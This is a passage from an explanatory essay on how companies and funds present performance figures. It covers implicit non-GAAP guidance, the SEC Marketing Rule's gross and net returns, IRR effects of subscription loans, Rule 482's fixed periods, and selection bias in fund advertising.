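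Adjusted earnings are still useful, since they are 4.4 to 9.4 times as persistent as the exclusions. In the earlier decade, though, the ratio was about 11 for operating earnings and 27 for cash flow. Investors who ignore the exclusions now lose considerably more information than they did in 2008, when they lost little.

### Forecasting the exclusions without the earnings

A company can avoid having to reconcile a forecast of adjusted earnings by forecasting only the costs it would exclude. In July 2009 the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson said it expected restructuring costs of $160 million to $190 million over two years, and its press release described them as one-time charges. The company published no forecast of adjusted earnings, but an analyst could easily infer which costs to leave out.

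In *Implicit Non-GAAP Earnings Guidance*, Kolev, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Wu (2025) studied forecasts made from 2005 to 2021 by companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies. They left out financial and real estate companies, and searched the remaining forecasts for 14 items often excluded from adjusted earnings, such as legal charges, write-downs and stock pay. In 26.4% of company-quarters, managers gave what the researchers call implicit guidance, meaning they forecast at least one of these items but not adjusted earnings. Managers forecast adjusted earnings openly in another 36.9%, so implicit guidance made up 41.7% of the two groups combined.

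Companies that issued these forecasts were more likely to later publish adjusted earnings for the period, although not every forecast of a restructuring charge is a hint. Analysts were 3.4 percentage points more likely to revise the exclusions in their own forecasts after implicit guidance, compared with an average of 35.7%. Some who had been forecasting only GAAP earnings began to exclude items. Analysts responded more strongly when the company also gave an adjusted forecast, so a company that gives only implicit guidance has less influence on them.

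Companies that gave implicit guidance were also less likely to receive an SEC comment letter about non-GAAP measures in each of the next three years than companies that forecast adjusted earnings openly. The results were similar after allowing for differences such as size and profitability. This is an association, and one innocent explanation is that a company that publishes fewer adjusted figures gives SEC staff fewer to object to.

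The study doesn't establish that companies chose implicit guidance to escape the rules. Its data begin two years after Regulation G, so there is no earlier period to compare, and forecasts of these items stayed about equally common throughout. The companies giving implicit guidance were also less likely to meet or beat analysts' forecasts, which would be unexpected if they were manipulating expectations. They tended to be smaller and to have fewer kinds of special item, so some may have had too few adjustments to make a full adjusted forecast worthwhile.

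Kolev, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Wu suggest that the SEC consider requiring companies, when they forecast an item they intend to leave out of adjusted earnings, to identify it as an expected exclusion. This would cost little and would tell small investors what analysts already infer. But the requirement would depend on what managers intend at the time, and a manager who wanted to avoid the label could say that the decision had not yet been made.

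## Showing fund returns after fees

A company can leave any of dozens of costs out of its adjusted earnings, but a gross return leaves out only the fees and expenses of investing. The SEC could therefore write a simpler rule for investment advisers, requiring any adviser that advertises a gross return to show the net return with it. But there are several ways to calculate a net return, and for a single investment within a fund, none of them may be correct.

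### What a fee costs over ten years

At 7% a year, $100,000 grows to about $196,700 in ten years. If fees take 1.5 percentage points a year, it grows at 5.5% to about $170,800. The difference of about $25,900 is more than a quarter of the profit before fees. If the manager charges the fee on the balance at the start of each year, the fees total about $19,300. The other $6,600 is what that money would have earned if it had stayed invested.

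The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the release that introduced the Marketing Rule, gives two reasons for requiring net returns. A gross return shown alone may imply that investors received all of it, and it hides the compounding effect of fees.

### The Marketing Rule's requirement

The Marketing Rule, formally Rule 206(4)-1, defines gross performance as a portfolio's results before deducting all the fees and expenses that a client or investor has paid, or would have paid, for the adviser's services. Net performance is the result after deducting them. An advertisement that shows gross performance must also show net performance, at least as prominently and in a format that makes the two easy to compare. Both figures must cover the same period and use the same type of return and the same method. An adviser may show net performance alone.

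This is stricter than the SEC staff's earlier policy on professional investors. In a 1988 letter, the staff accepted that institutions might not need net returns if a footnote gave an example of how fees would affect performance, according to PEI's *The SEC's advertising and marketing rules* (2019). The SEC's 2019 proposal for the Marketing Rule would have required net returns only in advertisements that could reach the general public. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade group, supported the distinction, and several commenters argued that professionals were unlikely to be misled. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, which represents investors in private funds, replied that many of these investors wanted both gross and net returns to check the adviser's calculation against their own. Others warned that advisers would struggle to keep two sets of advertisements separate.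 The SEC decided to require net returns for all audiences, and thought the burden would be modest because many advisers already published them.

Mutual funds have less choice, because the formula for their advertised returns already deducts expenses and sales charges. The SEC decided against prescribing a formula for advisers, whose investments vary more, but it did explain how to treat various costs:

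| Cost | Deduct it from the net return? |
|---|---|
| Advisory fees, including any share of profits | Yes |
| Advisory fees paid to underlying funds | Yes |
| Expenses the adviser pays and the client reimburses | Yes |
| Safekeeping fees paid to an outside bank | Optional |
| Safekeeping fees paid to the adviser | Yes |
| Administrative expenses | Depends on the facts |
| Tax on gains that the client pays outside the portfolio | No |

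A gross return can be calculated before trading costs, or after trading costs but before all other fees. An adviser who hasn't deducted trading costs should disclose this if it isn't clear from the context.

### Actual and model fees

Suppose that Northgate, the invented fund manager, has run a stock portfolio for pension plans for ten years. It earned 7% a year before fees, and Northgate charged the plans 0.5%. Northgate now wants to offer the same strategy to individuals for 1.5%. It could calculate two net returns:

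| | Return per year | Value of $100,000 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | 7.0% | $196,700 |
| Net of the fee the pension plans paid | 6.5% | $187,700 |
| Net of the fee individuals will pay | 5.5% | $170,800 |

The existing clients earned 6.5%, but an individual paying 1.5% would have earned 5.5%. No one actually earned the 5.5%, which an adviser calculates by deducting a model fee instead of the fee that clients actually paid. The rule allows a model fee if the resulting return is no higher than it would be with actual fees, or if the model fee equals the highest fee charged to the advertisement's intended audience.

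The requirement that Northgate use the 5.5% comes from footnote 590 of the SEC's release, not from that definition. The footnote covers audiences that will pay more than existing clients did. In those cases, the SEC wrote, the adviser "must use a model fee that reflects the anticipated fee" to avoid breaking the rule's general ban on misleading advertisements. The SEC took a similar view of portfolios whose owners pay no fee. The CFA Institute wanted advisers to be able to show these portfolios' actual returns and disclose how much of the money was charged no fee. The SEC thought investors might still expect returns that high, and said advisers should generally deduct a model fee.

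Some advisers read footnote 590 as a flat ban on using actual fees for such an audience. The SEC staff rejected that reading on 15 January 2026 in *Marketing Compliance* (2026), their published answers on the rule. They wrote that whether using actual fees is misleading depends on all the circumstances of the advertisement, including its disclosures, and that advisers may illustrate the effect of a higher fee by "various means". They gave no examples. Northgate could probably advertise the 6.5% if it said alongside it that new clients pay 1.5% and would have earned 5.5%. A vague warning that fees may be higher would be much riskier, because a reader couldn't use it to correct the figure.

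Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Allensworth, Porter and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Staff Issues Two New FAQs on Marketing Rule*, read the answer as confirming that advisers have flexibility to use actual fees. Alston & Bird (2026) still tells advisers that they must use a model fee when the audience will pay more, though it notes that the staff did not require one in every case. The first reading fits the staff's words better, but the more cautious one has some legal basis, because staff answers have no legal force while the footnote is part of a release that the commissioners adopted.

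Even before the change, many firms used actual fees. In the CFA Institute and Investment Adviser Association's *Survey Report on SEC Marketing Rule Compliance Practices* (2024), 37% of firms mainly used actual fees for the combined returns of similar portfolios, and 54% mainly used model fees. The 189 firms were probably more careful than average, since 80% claimed to follow the Global Investment Performance Standards, a voluntary code run by the CFA Institute. The survey doesn't show how many of the firms using actual fees were advertising to people who would pay higher fees.

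A model fee can also make a return look too low. Firms typically deduct the highest fee on their price list, according to the survey report, and a large pension plan would pay less. This error is safer for investors, but two advisers with identical portfolios and prices can still publish different net returns. *Comment Letter to SEC* (2020), on the proposed rule, suggested that advertisements to the public state which type of fee they had deducted and what fees a retail client should expect. The SEC chose not to prescribe disclosures like this and left advisers to decide what readers needed to avoid being misled.

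### Internal rate of return and borrowed money

Investors in a private fund usually promise a sum of money and pay it in stages, when the manager calls for it. Many of these funds report an internal rate of return (IRR), which accounts for when investors paid money in and got it back. The IRR is the discount rate at which all the payments in and out, valued as of the start, add up to zero. With one payment in and one out, it is the annual growth rate that turns the first amount into the second.

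Say a fund buys a company for $100 million and sells it three years later for $150 million. If investors provide the money at the start, the IRR is the r that solves

> 100 × (1 + r)³ = 150

which is 14.5%.

Now suppose the fund uses a subscription facility, a loan with the investors' unpaid commitments as security. It borrows the $100 million at 5% for the first year, and then investors pay $105 million to clear the debt. They get $150 million back two years later, so the equation becomes

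> 105 × (1 + r)² = 150

and the IRR rises to 19.5%. The fund owned the same company for the same three years, and its investors made $5 million less.

The higher figure is accurate. The investors kept their $100 million for an extra year and may have earned something on it elsewhere. But the 19.5% isn't evidence that the manager chose a better company. The loan raised the IRR because the company's value grew faster than 5% a year; if it had grown more slowly, the loan would have lowered the IRR.

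Deducting fees makes another misleading comparison possible. If the manager takes $10 million out of the sale proceeds, the results are:

| | Without the loan | With the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Gross IRR | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Net IRR | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| Investors' profit after fees | $40 million | $35 million |

Some advisers wanted to show a gross IRR calculated without the loan and a net IRR calculated with it. In this example, the gross return would be 14.5% and the net return 15.5%, making the return look higher after fees than before them. In February 2024 the SEC staff said such a comparison would break the Marketing Rule, because the two figures cover different periods and use different methods. Advisers have to calculate both figures either with the loan or without it.

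Both figures could still come from the more flattering column on the right. The staff partly addressed this by saying that an adviser can't show only a net IRR that includes the effect of the loan. The adviser must add either a comparable figure, such as the net IRR without the loan, or appropriate disclosures describing the loan's effect. The comparable figure is much more useful to investors, who could see that 3.6 points of the 15.5% came from borrowing. The staff did not say whether the disclosures have to include a number.

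### Returns on single investments

Private fund managers often advertise with case studies of deals that went well. The Marketing Rule treats these as extracted performance, "the performance results of a subset of investments extracted from a portfolio". An extract can be useful, as in the SEC's example of an adviser that has managed bonds as part of a mixed portfolio and wants to show its record to a client interested only in bonds. The rule allows this if the adviser provides the whole portfolio's results or offers to provide them promptly. The rule's definitions of gross and net performance also cover extracts, so an adviser that gives an extract's gross return must also give its net return.

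The net return on a single deal is hard to calculate because private fund managers mostly charge fees to the fund as a whole. Suppose Northgate runs a private fund that buys two companies for $50 million each. It sells one for $100 million, and the other becomes worthless. Northgate is entitled to 20% of the fund's profit, but the fund made none, so it collects nothing. When it calculates the successful deal's net return, Northgate could deduct nothing for its profit share, since investors paid none, or deduct the $10 million it would have collected if that deal had been the whole fund. Each method is defensible, and no one can tell from the fund's accounts which is right.

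Before the rule, private fund managers gave gross and net returns for the fund but only gross returns for single investments, according to Mondaq's *SEC Staff Says It's OK to Just Be Gross*. The SEC staff ended this practice in January 2023. Akin's *SEC Marketing Rule FAQ* (2024) reproduces their answer, which the SEC has since replaced. The staff reasoned that the provision on extracts had to cover even a single investment because it was partly meant to stop advisers from picking out profitable investments with hindsight.

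Advisers then had to choose how to calculate fees for one holding. Under the spread method, they subtract the difference between the fund's gross and net returns from the holding's gross return. Under the ratio method, they multiply the holding's gross return by the fund's net return divided by its gross return. If a fund earned an IRR of 10% before fees and 8% after, the two methods give these results:

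| Holding's gross IRR | Net IRR, spread method | Net IRR, ratio method |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 24% |
| 10% | 8% | 8% |
| −10% | −12% | −8% |

For the successful holding, the choice of method changes the net return by four points, twice the fund's own gap between gross and net. For the losing holding, the ratio method absurdly makes the loss smaller after fees are deducted. Among surveyed firms that calculated net IRRs for single investments, 53% used the spread method, 12% the ratio method and 35% something else. The survey report suggests that the ratio method may be more common than this, because most respondents managed traditional investments and 77% didn't calculate such figures. One firm said it chose a method case by case, with disclosure.

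Some firms stopped publishing figures instead. About half of the firms surveyed left out contribution to return, which shows how much each part of a portfolio added to the total, and many said they had removed figures like this because of the rule. One said it had no system for calculating them after fees. This gives some support to the industry's complaint that investors were losing information, but the survey doesn't separate firms that removed the figures from firms that had never published them.

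### The March 2025 answer

On 19 March 2025 the SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against an adviser that shows only an extract's gross return, provided that it

- clearly identifies the return as gross
- gives the whole portfolio's gross and net returns as well
- presents those at least as prominently as the extract, in a way that makes comparison easy
- calculates them over a period that includes the whole of the extract's period.

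The portfolio's returns don't have to be on the same page, and the staff suggested that putting them earlier in the advertisement could help. Many firms had been unsure whether to treat characteristics such as yield and contribution to return as performance, and a companion answer sets similar conditions for these. An adviser can't use the companion answer to show a portfolio's total return or IRR only before fees, whatever it calls the figure.

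Gibson Dunn's *New SEC Guidance Eases Requirements for Presentation of Gross Performance by Advisers* describes the answer as a reversal. In practice it was, although the staff still say that the rule itself requires a net return for an extract. The new conditions are stricter than the rule in one respect, because an adviser who relies on them must show the whole portfolio's returns rather than just offer to provide them.

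The change probably helps readers. If Northgate advertises a 30% return on one deal from a fund that returned 8% after fees, the main danger is that readers will take 30% as typical of the fund. Showing the fund's 8% corrects that impression directly, while a calculated net return of 28% or 24% for the deal would do little to correct it. But this only works if readers see the 8%, which could be several pages away from the case study.

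Advisers spent two years working out how to comply with an interpretation that the staff then abandoned. Dechert's *SEC Staff Resolves Net Performance Issues in New Marketing Rule Guidance* attributes the new answers to two years of discussions between the industry and the staff. The commissioners did not vote on the 2023 answer or its replacement, just as they did not vote on the staff's guidance on adjusted earnings.

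### Comparability against cost

The industry's main argument against calculated net returns was that they could mislead more than they informed. McDermott's *SEC Eases Marketing Rule Net Performance Requirement* reports an industry-wide concern that an extract's gross return, with adequate disclosure, would serve investors better. The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Statement on SEC Marketing Rule Relief for Investment Advisers* (2025) welcomed the planned change because it would let advisers share important information and reduce the risk of confusion. The table of spread and ratio results supports the industry's argument for single investments. The argument is much weaker for whole portfolios, where investors paid real fees that an adviser can easily deduct.

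Investor advocates wanted more standardization. The Consumer Federation of America (2020) supported the net-return requirement and asked for uniform principles for calculating performance. The Institutional Limited Partners Association wanted the SEC to list the fees that private funds must deduct, and said that even professional investors sometimes had trouble finding out what complex funds charged. The Investment Adviser Association replied that there was no single correct way to calculate a return. The SEC largely agreed, fearing that a fixed formula would keep advisers from presenting the most relevant figures.

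That is a good reason not to impose one formula on both a stock portfolio and a private equity fund, but a less convincing one for letting two advisers with similar stock portfolios deduct different kinds of fees without saying so. The Marketing Rule does not standardize an adviser's net return the way GAAP standardizes a company's earnings. It makes the gross and net returns within one advertisement comparable, but a pension plan choosing between two managers still has to ask each which fees it deducted and whether borrowing raised its IRR.

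## Fixed periods for fund returns

Deducting fees doesn't fix Northgate's advertisement. The 17.5% becomes 15.8%, but the three years still begin just after the fund's worst loss. Counting back from the same final day, Northgate could choose any of these returns, all accurate and all after fees:

| Period | Return per year |
|---|---|
| Last year | 10.3% |
| Last two years | 11.8% |
| Last three years | 15.8% |
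| Last four years | 3.8% |
| Last five years | 3.3% |

Adding a fourth year cuts the return by 12 points. If Northgate could also choose the end date, it could respond to a bad year by continuing to advertise the three good years before it. The SEC addressed this by requiring any mutual fund that advertises its performance to show its returns over one, five and ten years, even if another period looks better.

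### The formula in Rule 482

Rule 482 requires a fund to state its average annual total return for each period, which it finds by solving this equation for T:

> P(1 + T)ⁿ = ERV

- P is a hypothetical first payment of $1,000.
- T is the average annual total return.
- n is the number of years.
- ERV, the ending redeemable value, is what the investor would receive for the shares at the end of the period.

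The calculation assumes that the investor reinvested all payouts in the fund. It also deducts the fund's recurring fees and its maximum sales charge.

An investment of $1,000 in Northgate Growth five years ago would now be worth $1,178, so T is (1,178 ÷ 1,000)^(1/5) − 1, or 3.3%. The simple average of the five yearly returns is 4.8%, which overstates what investors earned because an investor who loses 25% needs a gain of 33% to recover the starting amount. The formula prevents this by also prescribing how funds average their returns.

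If Northgate took a 5% sales charge, only $950 of the $1,000 would go into the fund. The five-year return would fall by one point, to 2.3%, and the one-year return would fall from 10.3% to 4.8%.

Funds may add other periods, but not more prominently than the required ones. *Past Performance May Be an Illusion* (Phillips, Pukthuanthong and Rau, 2016) reports that most funds also give a three-year return by convention, perhaps because the rating firms Morningstar and Lipper rank funds over three years. Northgate could still publish its 15.8%, as long as the 10.3% and the 3.3% were at least as prominent.

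### How recent the returns must be

The SEC first proposed the rule in 1977 and standardized the return calculation in February 1988. The periods have to end with the latest completed calendar quarter, so that a fund can't choose a high point as the end date. But an advertisement in June could still give returns up to the end of March and leave out a crash in April.

The SEC addressed out-of-date returns in its 2003 amendments, which followed the performance advertising of 1999 and 2000. A fund advertisement whose returns are not current to the latest month-end must now give a telephone number or website where investors can get returns that are. As it did with the adjusted figures that executives quote on earnings calls, the SEC settled for requiring that the better information be available elsewhere.

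The Marketing Rule sets the same three periods for investment advisers and requires advisers to show them with equal prominence, as the legal summary *SEC modernizes and combines investment adviser advertising and cash solicitation rules* explains. Its end-date requirement is looser than the one for mutual funds. The periods must end no earlier than the last calendar year-end, and SEC staff allow a reasonable time after that, generally up to a month, to calculate the new returns. In November, an adviser can advertise returns that are more than ten months old, while a mutual fund's returns must run to the end of September.

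### The exemption for private funds

Private funds don't have to use the three periods. The usual argument for exempting them is that a private equity fund collects money in stages, buys companies and sells them years later, so its return over any one year means little. Suppose a new fund collects $10 million, spends $2 million on fees and puts the rest into a company it still values at cost at the end of its first year. Its return for that year is −20%, although nothing has gone wrong.

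These funds usually report an internal rate of return since they began, which can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a fund doubles $10 million in its first year and pays out the proceeds. It then collects another $10 million to buy a second company, which it sells at cost ten years later. Its internal rate of return since it began is 18.4% a year, even though it made no profit in the last ten of its eleven years.

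The exemption is also broader than the argument for it justifies. It covers hedge funds, many of which hold traded securities and calculate returns every month. They could easily produce one-, five- and ten-year returns, but only the general ban on misleading advertisements limits which periods they advertise.

### Returns since inception

A mutual fund less than ten years old can't report a ten-year return. Rule 482 lets it substitute the period since it began, and the Marketing Rule has a similar provision. For young funds, the start date of one required return therefore varies from fund to fund.

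*Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010) tested how people respond to such returns. Participants, 730 in all, were asked to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real funds that tracked the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The funds' returns before fees were almost identical, and participants got no other services from them, so the best choice was to put everything in the fund with the lowest fees.

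The participants were 391 Harvard staff, 252 people who were almost all Wharton MBA students, and 87 others, mostly college students. One randomly chosen student would receive any profit their portfolio made over the following year. Each staff member would receive any profit made in a single month, and choosing the cheapest fund over the most expensive raised the expected payment by $94.

The students chose from these funds:

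| Fund | Started | Cost of $10,000 for a year | One-year return | Five-year return, per year | Return since inception, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiant | October 1998 | $309 | 23.2% | −1.9% | 1.3% |
| UBS | October 1998 | $320 | 24.6% | −1.7% | 2.5% |
| Mason Street | March 1997 | $555 | 21.6% | −2.2% | 5.9% |
| Morgan Stanley | September 1997 | $589 | 21.1% | −2.3% | 2.5% |

The two cheap funds did better than the two expensive ones over both one year and five years. Mason Street had by far the best return since inception, mainly because it started when the index was at 757. The index had reached 1,047 by the time Allegiant started.

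All participants received the funds' prospectuses, and some also received a single page listing the funds' returns since inception. The MBA students who got this page chose portfolios with an average return since inception of 3.5%, compared with 3.1% for those who got only the prospectuses. For college students, the averages were 4.0% with the page and 2.9% without it. The college students who got the page also paid $55 more in fees as a result. The MBA students who got it paid $19 more, but that difference could be due to chance.

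The page had no effect on the staff, who seem to have found the past returns without help. The staff chose from a slightly different set of funds, and those given only the prospectuses put 38% of their money into the most expensive, Phoenix Insight. Its prospectus showed a one-year return of 9.8%, while the other three showed less than 2%. All four returns followed the same definition, but they weren't comparable because Phoenix had published its prospectus later. Its figure covered 2006, a good year for the market, while the others covered 2005. In the month that decided the staff's payments, Phoenix had the lowest return of the four before sales charges.

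Choi and colleagues deliberately chose funds whose returns since inception rose with their fees, so the experiment shows that people can be misled in this way, but not how often real investors are. Some students may also have taken the extra page as a hint from the experimenters. Still, the students were well educated and had money at stake, and the same prospectuses included five-year returns that would have pointed them to the low-fee funds. Requiring a comparable figure does not ensure that readers will give it more weight than a less comparable one.

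### When a bad year drops out

Even a prescribed period with a prescribed end date has a start date that moves. Suppose a fund returns −30% in one year and then 10% in each of the next four. An investment of $1,000 grows to $1,025, so the five-year return is 0.5% a year. In the sixth year the fund returns 0%:

| | Yearly returns in the five-year figure | Value of $1,000 | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
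| After year five | −30%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | $1,025 | 0.5% |
| After year six | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 0% | $1,464 | 7.9% |

The fund's five-year return has risen by more than seven points, even though the fund has just had its second-worst year. Someone who invested at the start still has $1,025.

The four years in the middle appear in both calculations, so they have no effect on the change. Only the year that enters and the year that leaves matter:

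> (1 + new T)⁵ ÷ (1 + old T)⁵ = (1 + return that enters) ÷ (1 + return that leaves)

Here the right-hand side is 1.00 ÷ 0.70. The five-year return rises whenever the new year is better than the one it replaces, and almost any year is better than a 30% loss. Even if the fund had lost 10% in the sixth year, its five-year return would have risen to 5.7%.

Fund managers know that a fund's reported return can rise when a bad quarter drops out of the period it covers. Phillips and colleagues quote a *Wall Street Journal* article from January 2007 in which Jerome Heppelmann, manager of the Old Mutual Focused Fund, said he was "very anxious to roll off" the first quarter of 2002. In that quarter, his fund held a large stake in Adelphia, a cable company that later filed for bankruptcy protection. The fund's five-year return had already risen from 2.8% to 6.4% a year during 2006.

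### How investors react to old returns

Phillips and colleagues examined whether investors respond to the new return, the old one or both. They used monthly data on actively managed US stock funds from 1992 to 2010. The sample averaged about 1,800 funds in the early years and 3,100 in the later ones. In each of 72 regressions, they related the change in a fund's share of all the money in the sample to its return in the latest month and its return in one earlier month, from 2 to 73 months back.

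A monthly return that is 13 months old has just dropped out of the one-year figure. If investors react to the published figure, they should put more money into a fund when a bad month reaches that age, so the coefficient on that month's return should be negative. The same should happen at 37 and 61 months, when a return leaves the three- and five-year figures. It should not happen at 25, 49 or 73 months, because funds don't usually advertise returns over two, four or six years.

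| Age of the monthly return | Figure it has just left | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | One-year | −0.33 |
| 25 months | Two-year | −0.27 |
| 37 months | Three-year | −0.43 |
| 49 months | Four-year | −0.17 |
| 61 months | Five-year | −0.28 |
| 73 months | Six-year | 0.06 |

The coefficient on the latest month's return averaged 0.31. Investors therefore reacted about as strongly to an old return dropping out as to a recent one being added, even though the dropout gave them no new information. When an old monthly return dropped out, each standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) by which it was lower was associated with extra flows of 1.7% to 2.7% of the fund's assets.

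The results fit the theory imperfectly. Many of the other coefficients also differed from zero, so the researchers compared each one with the average size of all 72, which was 0.145. By that test, the 13- and 37-month results stand out clearly and the 61-month result only weakly. The 25-month coefficient is almost as large as the 61-month one, though funds rarely advertise two-year returns. The results also depend on the years studied, since a market crash drops out of the one-, three- and five-year figures at different times.

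The finding held when the researchers measured returns relative to the S&P 500, so it isn't only because all stock funds looked better at once. It also held when they left out January returns, in case year-end dividends were distorting the results. Investors in funds sold to institutions and wealthy clients were at least as prone to the mistake as ordinary investors, which Phillips and colleagues take as a sign that the cause is inattention rather than ignorance.

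### Advertising and fees

A fund can't choose the period under Rule 482, but it can choose when to advertise. It knows years in advance when its worst year will drop out of the period, so it has plenty of time to prepare a campaign for then. This would be a form of displacement, because the fund would be choosing the timing of the advertisement instead of the period.

Phillips and colleagues studied magazine advertising by funds from 2005 to 2010. Funds spent $28.5 million in 2005 on advertisements featuring their returns over set periods, but $1.6 million in 2009, after the financial crisis. Individual funds spent more when their published returns were high. This link was about four times as strong when the year that had just dropped out of the three-year return was among the worst in the sample as when it was among the best (average coefficients of 0.29 and 0.07). Investors reacted most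 strongly to old returns in the funds that advertised this way, which suggests that the advertising worked.

Similarly, funds whose investors reacted more to old returns later charged higher fees. A one-standard-deviation increase in the reaction to a fund's own old returns was associated with 10.5% higher fees. When the reaction to old returns across the fund's whole category also rose by one standard deviation, fees were 20.1% higher, which would raise a fee of 1% of assets to about 1.2%. Most of the increase came from funds ending fee waivers, the temporary discounts they often give after poor performance.

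Fee waivers fell more sharply when a fund's return recovered because an old loss dropped out of the period, and existing investors then paid more for the same fund. For the five-year return, the coefficients were −0.33 when the year dropping out was among the worst and −0.15 when it was among the best. An innocent explanation, that funds withdraw a discount once performance recovers, would therefore account for only some of the increase in fees.

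In a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School (2015), Rau called this "clear evidence of opportunistic behaviour". The timing fits that description, and Heppelmann's remark shows that at least one manager was tracking the dates. But the regressions can't show why a particular fund raised its fee, and the advertising data are too irregular to analyze by month.

### Comparability and prediction

Fixed periods make returns comparable. Two funds' five-year returns to the same date cover the same market conditions, so the difference between those returns reflects what the funds held and what they charged. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the students' one- and five-year return columns correctly distinguished the cheap funds from the expensive ones.

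Prescribing the period does little to make past returns better predictors of future ones. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton point out in *Resisting the Lure of Past Performance* that investors tend to choose funds by past performance, although long-term studies find that funds don't consistently beat the average. Phillips and colleagues found that funds that attracted money because of old returns later did no better than others. A standard format may even make matters worse if readers assume, despite any warning, that a figure the SEC requires must be a useful guide.

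A fixed period also makes a fund's return comparable with other funds' returns, but not with its own earlier figure, because this year's five-year return and last year's share four of their five years. The fund earned nothing in the one new year, so the rise from 0.5% to 7.9% came from an earlier year's loss dropping out of the period and does not show a trend.

### Yearly and rolling returns

The simplest way to show that a year has dropped out of an average is to list each year's return separately. A reader who sees −30%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 0% can tell that the fund hasn't just improved. US rules for commodity trading programs, as published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), require annual returns for the last five calendar years and the year to date. They also require the worst "peak-to-valley draw-down", the largest fall from a high point to a later low. But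 the bad year drops off the list of annual returns after five years too, so an advertisement would have to keep it for one more year to explain the change in the average.

Rolling returns cover every possible start date. For the same six years, the three-year returns are −5.4%, 10%, 10% and 6.6% a year, depending on when the investor bought. The range shows how much lucky timing mattered. A drawback is that the windows overlap, so the first and last years count only once while the middle years count up to three times. A fund could also choose the most flattering window length unless a rule fixed it.

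Neither alternative would necessarily change what investors do. Monthly returns became much easier to find between 1992 and 2010, but over that period as a whole investors still reacted to old returns. Showing people the right information directly may help more. When Choi and colleagues gave participants a page listing the funds' fees, which were already in the prospectuses, MBA students paid $55 less in fees on average and staff paid $24 less. Even then, only 19% of the MBA students and 9% of the staff put all their money in the cheapest fund.

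A fund could also reconcile its new five-year return to the old one, much as a company reconciles adjusted earnings to GAAP. It would divide last year's $1,025 by 0.70 to remove the year that dropped out of the period, then multiply by 1.00 to add the new year, which gives $1,464. Rule 482 doesn't require this reconciliation, but it would take two lines and show that the whole improvement came from dropping the bad year.

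## Choosing which funds, accounts and benchmarks to show

Northgate can choose which of its four funds to advertise. It can wait until one has good returns over one, five and ten years, calculate all three by the SEC's formula, and leave out the other funds. A reader may then credit Northgate with skill when one of its funds has merely been lucky.

### The luckiest of many funds

Suppose a company's managers have no skill, and each of its funds has an even chance of beating the market in any year. A given fund then has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of beating the market five years in a row. If the company runs 32 such funds, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

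> 1 − (31/32)³² = 64%

The best fund's return also rises with the number of funds. Assume that every fund's five-year return is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 7% a year and a standard deviation of four points:

| Funds the company runs | Expected five-year return of the best one, per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 13.2% |
| 30 | 15.2% |
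| 100 | 17.0% |

Investors can expect 7% over the next five years from whichever fund the company advertises. Real funds at one company often hold the same stocks, so the best one would stand out less than in this table. But to discount the advertised return, a reader would need to know how many funds there were and how widely their returns varied.

### Advertised funds before and after

*Truth in Mutual Fund Advertising* (Jain and Wu, 2000) examined 294 funds advertised in *Barron's* or *Money* magazine in the mid-1990s. According to *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015), these funds beat others with the same investment objective by an average of almost six percentage points in the 12 months before the advertisement. They beat the S&P 500 by almost two points, and their lead after adjusting for risk was just over one point.

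Jain and Wu asked whether companies advertise funds they have reason to expect will keep doing well. If so, the funds should have kept some of their lead over their benchmarks after the advertisements, but they did no better than the benchmarks. The results fit the simpler explanation that companies use past returns to attract money.

*Mutual Fund Advertising* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that advertised funds took in about 20% more money than similar funds that weren't advertised. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of advertising from other reasons the funds might have been popular. Dolatabadi's *Advertising mutual funds* addressed that problem by using changes in advertising that had little to do with the funds themselves, such as those caused by political campaigns. It also found that advertising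 increases flows into a fund. Gallaher, Kaniel and Starks's *Advertising and Mutual Funds* found that advertising a particular fund works mainly by persuading existing investors to stay, so some of the money that advertising brings may come from people who already own the fund.

### Readers who overlook the selection

Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, first measured how selective companies are, using advertisements from *BusinessWeek* and *Fortune*. They ranked each advertised stock fund against the other stock funds at the same company:

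| Period | Median rank among funds with the same objective | Median rank among all the company's stock funds |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 80th percentile | 79th percentile |
| Five years | 100th percentile | 88th percentile |
| Ten years | 100th percentile | 88th percentile |

A company may have only a few funds with the same objective, so the last column is probably the better guide. Either way, companies mostly advertised funds that had performed well.

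The researchers then tested whether readers allow for this selection. They showed people an advertisement for two funds at an invented company, both of which had beaten the S&P 500 by several percentage points a year. One version mentioned that the company ran only these two funds, so it could not have left out worse ones. Another version, like most real advertisements, didn't give the number of funds. Both groups thought equally well of the company and were equally willing to invest in a new fund it was launching. Financial professionals, like novices, failed to consider that the company might have left out worse funds.

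In another experiment, participants saw an advertisement for two Fidelity growth funds. Some also received a reminder that Fidelity ran 30 growth funds. Those who didn't get the reminder were more likely to expect Fidelity's funds to beat the market, and more willing to invest in a new one. They knew that Fidelity selected which funds to advertise but didn't use that knowledge when judging the returns. All but one participant agreed that Fidelity probably advertised funds with better-than-average records, and 77% wrote without prompting that it advertised its best performers.

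These experiments measured opinions and intentions, so they don't show how much money real investors lose. But they suggest a simple remedy, since a single number, 30, made readers more skeptical. Rule 482 doesn't require funds to publish that number. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising for most other products, goes further in its guides on testimonials. Taha explains that if someone in an advertisement lost 30 pounds on a diet product and most users lose much less, the advertiser generally has to disclose the typical result as well.

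GAO was less worried about fund advertising. It estimated from a random sample of 300 advertisements from 2006 to 2010 that 35% contained some performance information and only 9% focused on it. It also asked regulators to search more than 50,000 complaints and inquiries, and three appeared to involve misleading fund advertisements. The small share of advertisements that focused on performance suggests the problem was uncommon, at least in years that included a market crash. The small number of complaints is much weaker evidence, because an investor who mistakes luck for skill has no reason to complain.

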